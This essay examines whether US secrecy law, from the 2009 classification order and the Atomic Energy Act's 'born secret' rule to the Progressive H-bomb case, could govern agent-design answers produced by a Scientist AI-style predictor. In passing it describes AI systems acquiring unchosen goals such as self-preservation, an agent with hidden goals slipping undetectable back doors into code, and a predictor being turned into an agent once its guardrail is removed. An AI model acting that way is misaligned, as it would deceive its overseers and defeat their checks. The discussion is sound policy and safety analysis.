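# Secrecy Precedents for Machine-Generated Knowledge About Building AI Agents

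## What knowledge is in question, and what does it mean to classify it?

Dual-use knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A chemist who works out how a nerve agent disables the body has also learned where an antidote should act. Since the 1940s, governments, journals and scientists have tried several ways of handling such findings. US law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. Export officials long treated strong encryption much like arms. In 2011 and 2012, scientists and officials argued over whether two journals should publish the full methods of experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In all these cases, people made the discoveries at a human pace, and someone could read each one.

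An AI system that answers research questions in bulk will get questions about how to build agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps to reach a goal. Some answers will help people build useful agents, some will help them build dangerous ones, and many will do both. Whether any existing arrangement could govern these answers depends on what they contain and how far current secrecy law reaches.

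### What a predictor does

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and does not pursue goals of its own. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, a project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and is scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. Its world model proposes theories to explain the observed data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The paper proposes this design because present training methods, which reward AI systems for imitating or pleasing people, may also give them goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation.

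The user gives the predictor a statement and gets back a probability that it is true. In the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later and more mathematical account, writes the output as Q(y | x), the estimated probability that statement y is true in context x. The target for this estimate is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by starting from a prior belief and updating it on all the training data.

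Ordinary language models learn to predict what a person would write next. To avoid this, the designers enter measurements, program outputs and proved theorems in the training data as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. The predictor then has to estimate whether the recorded claim is true. Another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, like the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor scores each statement, and the system can return them with the final number. An answer may therefore include reasons, which makes it more useful to whoever asked, whether they intend to help or harm.

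The design can also withhold answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor again to estimate how much more likely some listed harm becomes if the user sees the answer than if the user sees nothing. If the increase exceeds a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

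Such a guardrail is already a kind of secrecy system, and a very fast one, but it depends on whoever runs it. A laboratory with its own predictor can set the threshold wherever it likes. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio called the threshold a "normative choice" for society to make and acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could remove the guardrail.

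### Asking it how to build agents

People could get agent designs from a predictor by using it as intended. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed research on AI as one of its three main uses, alongside general science and checking other AI systems' actions. They want human scientists to use it to find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They would ask a predictor rather than an agent because an agent with hidden goals might propose code with back doors that no human reviewer can detect. They think the question is worth answering because a safe agent may be necessary to stop a dangerous one if someone else builds it.

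By 2026 Bengio had gone further, telling 80,000 Hours of a plan to use the predictor itself to "construct a policy, construct an agent", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The predictor would estimate the probability that each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would use those estimates to choose what to do. Bengio thinks that training the acting and checking parts together can preserve the safety guarantees. In the same conversation, Bengio begged companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI. If companies took that advice and still automated their research, they would be sending their questions about agents to something like a predictor.

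Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals of its own. The proof does not cover misuse by people or the safety of agents that others build on top of the predictor. The 2025 paper had described how a bad actor can turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and telling it what happens after each step. To prevent this, the paper called for technical guardrails, security around the system, and "legal and regulatory means", which it did not specify.

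The problem therefore seems to get worse as the predictor becomes more accurate and honest, because its answers become more useful to someone building dangerous agents. A well-calibrated answer about agent design saves the builder months of failed experiments that would follow from a vague or unreliable one.

Agent designs might also appear in answers to questions that didn't ask for them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short critical post on an online forum, gives the example of asking how to cure cancer, where the steps in the answer could include building an agent to do it. A guardrail could catch such an answer if its designers had listed agent-building as a harm, so the example doesn't justify the post's broader suggestion that the whole proposal is unsafe. It is a sound warning, though, against classifying answers by the topic of the question.

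### Design findings, and a laboratory that asks 10,000 questions a day

A design finding is an answer from a predictor from which someone can learn how to build an agent, or which agent design will work. To test the law against a definite case, suppose a private American laboratory with no government contract runs a predictor on its own computers and gets 10,000 answers a day to its questions about agent designs. The figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because people need not write the questions. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator whose proposals are judged by a neutral estimator. The laboratory could work the same way, with one program generating candidate designs and the predictor scoring them. Most of the scores will be low. Three of the day's answers are worth naming.

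The regularity is that agents from one broad family of designs keep improving as their builders add computing power, while agents from another level off. The predictor gives this a high probability. Nobody could build anything directly from it, but a well-funded group could use it to decide where to invest.

The recipe is a complete specification for an agent that runs for months without supervision. It covers the agent's parts, the order of training, and how the agent keeps track of its task. The predictor rates it very likely to work, and a competent team with enough hardware could follow it.

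The warning concerns an agent design that many companies already use. According to the predictor, agents of this design fail dangerously under certain conditions. The Explainer's statements include a change that repairs the fault. Everyone who runs such an agent needs this information, but anyone who wants to make those agents fail would also want it, preferably before their operators repair them.

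Unlike most older secrets, the recipe was contained in the question put to the predictor. The generator produced the specification, along with thousands of others that day, and the predictor added only a number. Without that number, the specification is one more untested idea among many. A rule that controlled only the predictor's output would therefore control only a decimal fraction. To be useful, the rule would have to cover the question and answer together.

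### What ordinary classification requires

Classification is a legal decision that information is secret and may go only to authorised people. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Obama, still sets the rules for most US government secrets. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that supervises the system, relied on the order in a notice about how agencies should handle classified information when they use AI tools (ISOO, 2026).

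An item of information becomes classified only if four conditions hold together:

1. An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight listed categories.
4. The official finds that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

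An official must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and those to whom they delegate the power in writing, can classify information. A scientist without that power cannot classify an alarming result, but someone who works under a government contract or grant can protect the result temporarily and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

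The laboratory's recipe is not "information" as the order defines it, however dangerous it may be, because the definition covers only knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. It makes no difference that a machine produced the text, since the definition includes any form of knowledge that people can communicate. The recipe would easily fit one of the order's categories, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and an official could probably describe the damage from disclosing it.

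The rule for companies that do classified work for the government, *§ 117.13 Classification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, confirms this reading. If a contractor develops information outside its classified contracts that seems to need classification, it must protect the information and submit it. The information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received and the government has some ownership or control over it. The regulation notes one exception, for privately generated nuclear information, which the Department of Energy may classify under the Atomic Energy Act, but no such exception exists for information about building agents.

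Officials can ordinarily give advice. NASA's rule on outside proposals, *§ 1203.405* of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers proposals that the agency declines to support but would think worth classifying if the government had jurisdiction over them. NASA should then explain to the proposer why safeguarding would be appropriate, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to give.

The order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This exemption seems to cover the regularity. It does not cover the recipe, which is a set of engineering instructions, and the warning falls somewhere between the two. But "clearly" is open to interpretation, and an official who regards advanced agents as a military matter could say that any general truth about which of them scale is clearly related to national security. Ownership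 therefore protects a private laboratory better than this exemption does.

The White House order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items when the collection reveals a further connection that itself meets the standards. This provision would suit predictors unusually well if ownership were not an obstacle. A day's log of 10,000 answers is such a collection. Each low score reveals little alone, but together they show which designs are dead ends and which are not.

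So a private predictor's answers mostly fall outside ordinary classification, though this depends on how private the predictor is. If an agency hired the laboratory to run these queries, the laboratory would be producing the answers for the government, and the second condition would hold. Such arrangements may become more common. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Under an executive order from the same week, a classified benchmark measures the cyber capability of frontier models, according to R&D World. The government can keep this benchmark secret without any new law, but testing a company's model on it does not by itself make the model or its answers government information.

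### Prior restraint, and six questions for any secrecy rule

The sanctions in the order apply to government officers and employees, and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. All have some tie to the government and have generally accepted secrecy along with it. The laboratory in the example has not agreed to secrecy, so to keep it from publishing the recipe, the government would have to forbid the publication.

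Lawyers call a government ban on speech before its publication prior restraint. A court considering punishment after publication can examine the text's effects, whereas a restraint rests on a forecast of them. For something like the recipe, the forecast may be all there is to go on, since copies would spread within hours and a later fine would not retrieve them. Secrecy for design findings therefore quickly raises constitutional questions. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how AI legislation might fare in court, takes a classification scheme for AI research as one of its two main cases and lists the First Amendment, which protects speech, among the grounds for challenge. A company that sets its own guardrail to "noprediction" raises no such issue, because only a government can impose prior restraint, but a statute that dictated the setting might well raise it.

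Secrecy regimes differ in more than severity. Six questions cover the differences that matter for design findings, and the table gives the answers for ordinary classification.

| Question | Ordinary classification under the 2009 order |
|---|---|
| What triggers control? | A decision about particular information; nothing is secret until someone makes it |
| Who decides? | An authorised government official |
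| Does it bind private parties? | Only those with a tie to the government, such as contractors and grantees |
| How fast does it work? | No general deadline; 30 days when a contractor or grantee submits a result |
| Does it reach across borders? | It protects secrets that foreign governments share, but does not bind foreign researchers working on their own |
| How does information become public again? | On a date or event set at the start, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions |

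Speed and borders are the biggest difficulties in applying the order to this example, even if we ignore the ownership condition. An agency may take 30 days to review one submitted recipe, and in that time the laboratory's predictor gives another 300,000 answers. Meanwhile, a laboratory abroad with its own predictor and no access to the American work may reach the same recipe. American classification does nothing to prevent this kind of independent rediscovery.

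The rules on declassification are designed for information that stays sensitive for years. An official who cannot name an earlier date marks the information for declassification after 10 years, or after as many as 25 if its sensitivity requires it. When first classifying information, the official may set a longer period only if the information would reveal a confidential human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A leak does not automatically end classification. Even 10 years would be far too long for the warning, because the companies that run the faulty design need the repair now and most of them have no security clearance.

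## How does the nuclear "born secret" rule work?

Ordinary classification does not cover the laboratory's recipe, because the government does not own the recipe and no official has ruled on it. The US Atomic Energy Act requires neither ownership nor a ruling. Under the Act, information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials is "born secret", meaning secret by law from the moment of creation, whoever created it. Congress passed the Act in 1946, six years after physicists began keeping nuclear secrets without any help from the government.

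### The physicists' own censorship

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, which could be used for power or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now lived in New York, had been thinking about such a reaction since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), describes how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

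In March 1939 a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and a few other émigrés then proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists promised their support, and Fermi, who disliked the idea, agreed to go along with the majority.

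Joliot refused. The Paris group disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If a rival published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought papers passed privately among four countries would reach Germany anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

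The war changed people's minds, and in June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates. Scientists ran this entire system of prepublication review and limited distribution. Szilard had sought official help that April, and an admiral had suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Szilard had also asked for a fund to compensate young physicists for giving up publications their careers depended on.

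One important paper was published despite the voluntary secrecy. On 15 June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. They had not connected their work with fission. A few weeks earlier Louis Turner of Princeton had predicted the whole route to plutonium in a paper, which Szilard had persuaded him to delay. Voluntary secrecy failed with the Berkeley paper because it depends on authors recognising the significance of what they have found.

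### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate, but nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbed. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it very small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked him to.

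In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, got a much higher figure than Fermi's. The German project gave up graphite for heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, part of an Oak Ridge National Laboratory history of classification, likewise suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently.

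*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that this story is largely wrong. Both sides had used the same inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime results with modern data.

| Material | Neutron absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
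|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| US commercial graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| US graphite from purer coke (Speer) | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| US nuclear-grade graphite (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Bothe's graphite did absorb too many neutrons, mainly because it contained boron. German scientists found this out themselves. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen reported the boron in April 1941, and the army's February 1942 review acknowledged it but concluded that Germany could not in practice make purer carbon. The Americans could make it because they had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues calculated that switching to this coke reduced absorption by 1.0 millibarn and that extra purification reduced it by another 0.4.

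The dates also count against the older story. Siemens had made its graphite from imported American petroleum coke until the imports stopped in January 1940, about three months before Fermi and Anderson took their measurement. Publishing the measurement could not have restored that supply. It might have encouraged the German army to give graphite a higher priority, but coke was so scarce that steelmakers could not get enough. The graphite case is therefore much weaker evidence for secrecy than its reputation suggests. It is also an early example of independent rediscovery, because Szilard in New York and Hanle in Göttingen both worked out that boron was escaping when scientists burned graphite to measure its impurities.

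### What Congress controlled, and why it drew no finer line

The army took over the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and gave people only the information they needed for their own tasks. Project officials treated everything about atomic energy as secret from the start. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, they gave little thought to the principles behind this secrecy until the end of the war, when they began to consider releasing some of the information.

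Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Lawmakers found the line between the two too hard to draw. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and in early 1946 news of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada made them favor stricter controls. The final Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, controlled both kinds of information.

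Anyone drafting a rule for design findings would have the same trouble with the laboratory's warning, because it contains both a general truth about a family of agents and instructions for a repair.

By 1954 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower had offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act that year, keeping the born-secret rule but making secrets easier to release. Under the 1946 Act, officials could declassify information only if they could do so without "adversely affecting" the common defence and security. The 1954 Act requires only that publication pose no "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgment.

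### From creation to release

The 1954 Act, which is still in force, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning any of the following:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition depends entirely on subject matter, except that it excludes whatever officials have declassified or moved into another category. Nobody has to show that disclosure would cause damage, and the government need not own the information or even know that it exists. As Quist explains, the Act gives the government no power to make information Restricted Data, only the power to release it. People without a security clearance can therefore create Restricted Data that they have no right to possess. The Act does not forbid the discovery, but they may not communicate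 it to anyone without authorisation.

Restricted Data can be made public only through Section 142 of the Act. It requires the Department of Energy, which now fills the Atomic Energy Commission's role, to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever can be published without undue risk. The section also allows two kinds of transfer that keep information secret under different rules. The department can agree with the Department of Defense to move information on the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information stays classified, but military personnel can see it with their ordinary clearances. The department can make a similar transfer with the Director of National Intelligence for information on other countries' nuclear programmes.

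That second transfer exists because the definition has no geographical limit. Quist infers from this that nuclear information from abroad is also Restricted Data. An American who receives a foreign weapon design must therefore treat it as secret, though the foreign scientist who produced it remains free to publish.

Under the criminal provision, someone who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Without that intent, disclosure is still a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, if the person had "reason to believe" the data would be used for either purpose. Anyone who publishes a weapon design can expect foreign governments to read it, so this second test probably gives little protection to an author who means no harm.

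The government can also ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure. In 1979 it obtained one against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb. Much of the law's effect may come from the threat of such action. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records Representative Paul McCloskey asking whether the threat of using the law was the department's key weapon, more than the law itself. The department's deputy general counsel replied that this "may very well be true".

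Companies needed access to secret information to build nuclear power stations, but the 1954 Act did not expressly provide for commercial access. In April 1955 the commission therefore used its administrative powers to create access permits. A permit holder could use Restricted Data on civilian applications in a "business, trade or profession". The commission also introduced a limited clearance, the L clearance, alongside the full Q clearance, for people who needed only the lowest level of secret information. The Code of Federal Regulations (1976) excludes weapon design and Top Secret information from the permits.

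Access also gave the government influence. In the 1960s, four companies got permits for private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. The commission later asked them to stop, and they did.

### How officials apply it

The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* (2021) traces American nuclear secrecy from its origins, calls this secrecy a "regime". According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-11* (2023), he means the ideas, activities and organisations meant to put secrecy into practice. Most of the regime's daily activity follows *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

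Suppose an engineer at a weapons laboratory writes a report on how a metal behaves at the pressures inside a nuclear explosion. The engineer must first protect the draft at the highest level of secrecy it might need. A reviewer called a Restricted Data derivative classifier then checks it against a classification guide, a detailed list of which facts are secret and at what level. Reviewers may judge only subjects they have expertise in, and they retrain every two years. If the engineer wants to publish the report, the Department of Energy must also review it.

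When no topic in the guides covers the report, the reviewer cannot decide alone and must send it to the department's Director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance classifies it or, if the question is new, 90 days from receipt to decide. Until then, everyone must treat the report as at least Secret, the middle of three levels. The decision goes into a guide where appropriate, so that later reviewers can apply it themselves.

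The Director starts from two lists of presumptions. The first has six areas that are generally secret, including detailed weapon designs and material properties that are useful mainly for designing weapons, which would cover the engineer's report. The second has 14 areas that are generally open, including basic physics and mathematics, civilian power reactors, and the properties of uranium at ordinary temperature and pressure. The Director then considers factors such as how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group get a weapon, and what the public would gain from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information.

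This resembles the decision that born-secret information supposedly does not need, but the regulation presumes that new information within the definition is secret until the Director rules. Quist, writing about an earlier version, doubted that the Act gives officials so much discretion. The department departs furthest from the statute on private work, which it treats as Restricted Data only after the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy makes a written determination.

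People with access to Restricted Data also may not confirm, expand on, or comment on the accuracy of anything in print that they suspect is secret. The department can respond to a Freedom of Information Act request by refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, if its existence is itself secret.

Under this no-comment rule, nuclear officials treat confirming a published design as a disclosure in itself, because readers then learn which of the many circulating designs to trust. A predictor's score confirms the laboratory's recipe in the same way.

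### Did it slow the spread of weapons?

*Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet archived by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the Act's purpose as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Slowing the spread is a more modest aim than preventing it, and a fairer standard for judging the Act's results.

Mark and Scher, whose *Governing AI R&D* offers the Act as a precedent for AI research, point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely reported cases of a non-state group acquiring one. They do not claim that secrecy explains this, writing that its success "may be indirect". They also note that building atomic weapons "required infrastructure", which suggests a rival explanation. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to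 hide. If material was the main constraint, there might have been about nine nuclear states even if every design had been public.

The small number of nuclear states does not settle the matter, because both explanations predict it. Specific cases are more informative. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act, so secrecy did not hold off a determined state with spies and an industrial base for long. The German graphite programme failed because it lacked pure material, even after its scientists had identified the problem.

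Quist describes how, in 1954, the United States stopped assuming that it had to withhold reactor technology from other countries and began relying on safeguards to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Many countries then learned to build and run reactors, and most of them never made a bomb. Treaties, alliances and a lack of interest explain some of that restraint, so this is not a clean test, but it is evidence against the view that a lack of reactor knowledge had been stopping countries from building bombs.

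Secrecy and scarcity partly overlap as explanations, because some of the secrets concern how to make the scarce material. The current regulation presumes that information on civilian reactors is open but makes an exception for enrichment technology. Pakistan shows why that exception matters. Lack of knowledge was a real obstacle to its enrichment programme, which overcame it by drawing on centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had stolen from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

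Controlling nuclear material probably did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than keeping bomb designs secret, and secrecy helped most where it protected the means of producing that material. In 1980, however, the Department of Energy told the House committee that the born-secret concept was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. It cited the danger of proliferation and the courts' willingness to enforce the Act, but neither shows that secrecy had kept anyone from getting a bomb.

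For design findings, much depends on whether agents have a bottleneck like plutonium. Mark and Scher suggest computer chips. A team following the laboratory's recipe would certainly need many chips, but companies sell them and rent out computing power for many ordinary purposes, while plutonium has no similar market. Secrecy about agents would therefore have to limit their spread with less help from controls on materials than secrecy about bombs had.

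### Over-classification and the reviews of the 1990s

The breadth of the definition drew early criticism. Quist quotes two commentators on the 1946 Act who compared its information rules to the magic of a tribe that walls up the image of its war god for fear that someone will copy it. Wellerstein objects on legal grounds, writing in a passage quoted by Physics World that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret wherever and with whomever it originates. FAS, discussing Wellerstein's book, calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

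Secrecy also caused problems within the Manhattan Project. Quist reports that the project's strict division of knowledge caused a significant delay at least once. It also allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge. People handling the material could hardly guard against that danger if nobody had told them about it.

Over-classification happens partly because Restricted Data stays secret by default. Ordinary secrets have an expiry date, however distant, but Restricted Data never becomes public until an authorised person declassifies it. Anyone may propose a declassification, and the department must review its guides at least once every five years.

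The House committee found similar inertia in a related scheme, the secrecy orders that defence agencies can place on patent applications. For about 20 years from the end of the 1950s, between 4,100 and 5,100 of these orders were in force at any time. In one case, the Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application lasted until February 1975.

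After the Cold War, the Department of Energy tried to reverse the habit of secrecy. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began a campaign of openness by disclosing 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. Quist records that in 1998 the department published its rules on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data as regulations for the first time, including 14 areas of information that officials should presume unclassified. The current version also forbids officials from using classification to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, and from classifying information that bears solely on public health and safety.

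The 1998 rules favoured openness in some respects, but they also let officials classify new findings in a subject that the department had already declassified, provided the findings had not spread widely. The reforms changed only how officials use their discretion. The Act's definition still covers "all data" on its three subjects, including whatever a private citizen works out alone.

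## Does the rule hold when someone works a design out from public sources?

A predictor trained on public data would reach a dangerous design much as a well-read outsider might, by combining public facts and working out what is missing. As written, the born-secret rule covers that outsider too. American officials have applied it to a journalist, a student, three young physicists at a weapons laboratory, and an Australian company, but only the journalist's case went to court.

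### What Howard Morland put together

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he collected published material and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees. He usually told people who he was and what he was writing. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents, though someone may have inadvertently revealed an idea to him. He pieced together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would make public debate about them more critical.

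According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the finished article to the department in late February 1979 and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the magazine could print the rest. Its lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

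### The government's argument and the injunction

The magazine's main defence was that its information was already public. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. The government accepted that some of the information was public but claimed the power to censor even public facts if they threatened immediate and irreparable harm once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Its lawyers argued that the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

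Warren largely agreed. He credited Morland with skill, because an author has to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and ask the right questions or guess well. He cited as an example the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. On this view, a finding can be secret in practice even when all the facts behind it are in a library, because few people can combine them.

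Warren worried that the article could save a medium-sized country time by giving it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it, since that takes a large industry and many good scientists. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an essential step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that about a year passed before any physicist noticed. The laboratory's log of low scores would save others time in the same way, by showing them which approaches had scored poorly.

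The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren answered that those papers were historical, that the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and that no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied. He added that the likely harm from Morland's article would have justified an injunction even without the Act. This remark matters for design findings because no such statute covers them, but a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

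Warren decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage the freedom of the press, but later courts or legislatures could repair that damage. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help bring about a nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". The problem with this argument is that it would justify stopping publication almost regardless of how likely the disaster is. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting the bomb, or getting it sooner. An official could say something similar about nearly any finding on powerful agents, including the regularity.

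Before ruling, Warren offered both sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and on 26 March he issued the injunction.

Warren's findings limit what we can learn about predictors from the case. He found that some of the vital concepts in the article were not public, so he never had to rule on a text made entirely of public facts. The government's theory covers such a text, but his ruling does not depend on that part of the theory.

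### How the secret got out

That spring a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it and another report by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused in June in a second opinion under the same title. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the two reports, but he held that a mistaken release does not put a document in the public domain. He also dismissed several recent press articles as too speculative to count. He saw a marked difference between specifying the key concepts and "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important".

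By that distinction, the laboratory's untested specifications would be mere mentions until the predictor gave one of them a high score.

The secrecy also affected the trial. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because these required signing agreements that would limit what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they learned. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, officials classified Warren's response to the request to lift the injunction and did not let the defendants read it.

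Meanwhile, other people kept publishing. In April, scientists at Argonne had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's own sworn statements confirmed something readers could not have learned from open sources, that Morland's design was substantially correct. MTSU reports that the Department of Energy classified their letter and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, had been running a contest to be the first to have a bomb design classified. In August he wrote to another senator, describing a design he had worked out from public sources without seeing Morland's article. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September.

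The government then dropped the case as moot. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and dated 1 October, consists of the single word "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in November, after an injunction of about six months, and the Justice Department later announced it would not prosecute anyone. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally use the born-secret rule to silence a private citizen who worked something out independently.

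Events since then give only weak support to Warren's fear. Experts still dispute whether any more countries have built a hydrogen bomb since 1979. That may show that the article was harmless, or only that the industrial obstacles he described are very high.

Officials also found it hard to tell independent rediscovery from a leak. Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, had used library material to write articles on the bomb that repeated some of Morland's mistakes. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper article from the time, reports that officials suspected someone with secret knowledge had helped. Manning's editor attributed the shared mistakes to both writers using the same public sources. The same doubt would arise constantly with predictors. Two laboratories that train on much the same public data should expect their systems to share errors, so a shared error would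 be very weak evidence that one had stolen from the other.

### Three physicists, a student and a company

The government had already tested whether a capable outsider could derive a weapon design. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released the surviving records of this test, the Nth Country Experiment. The name came from the worry that an unknown number of countries would follow France, which became the fourth nuclear power in 1960. In spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public literature alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

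Livermore expected the work to take one year, but it took three, part-time. The laboratory put the total effort at "three man years". Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966 and submitted it to a "hypothetical test" the next April. They then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the project's report, told them only after their last briefing at Livermore that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

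The laboratory let the physicists communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, because its managers feared that even a raised eyebrow might tell the physicists whether they were on the right track. The physicists therefore worked for three years without an informed judgment on each idea as it came up, which a predictor would give.
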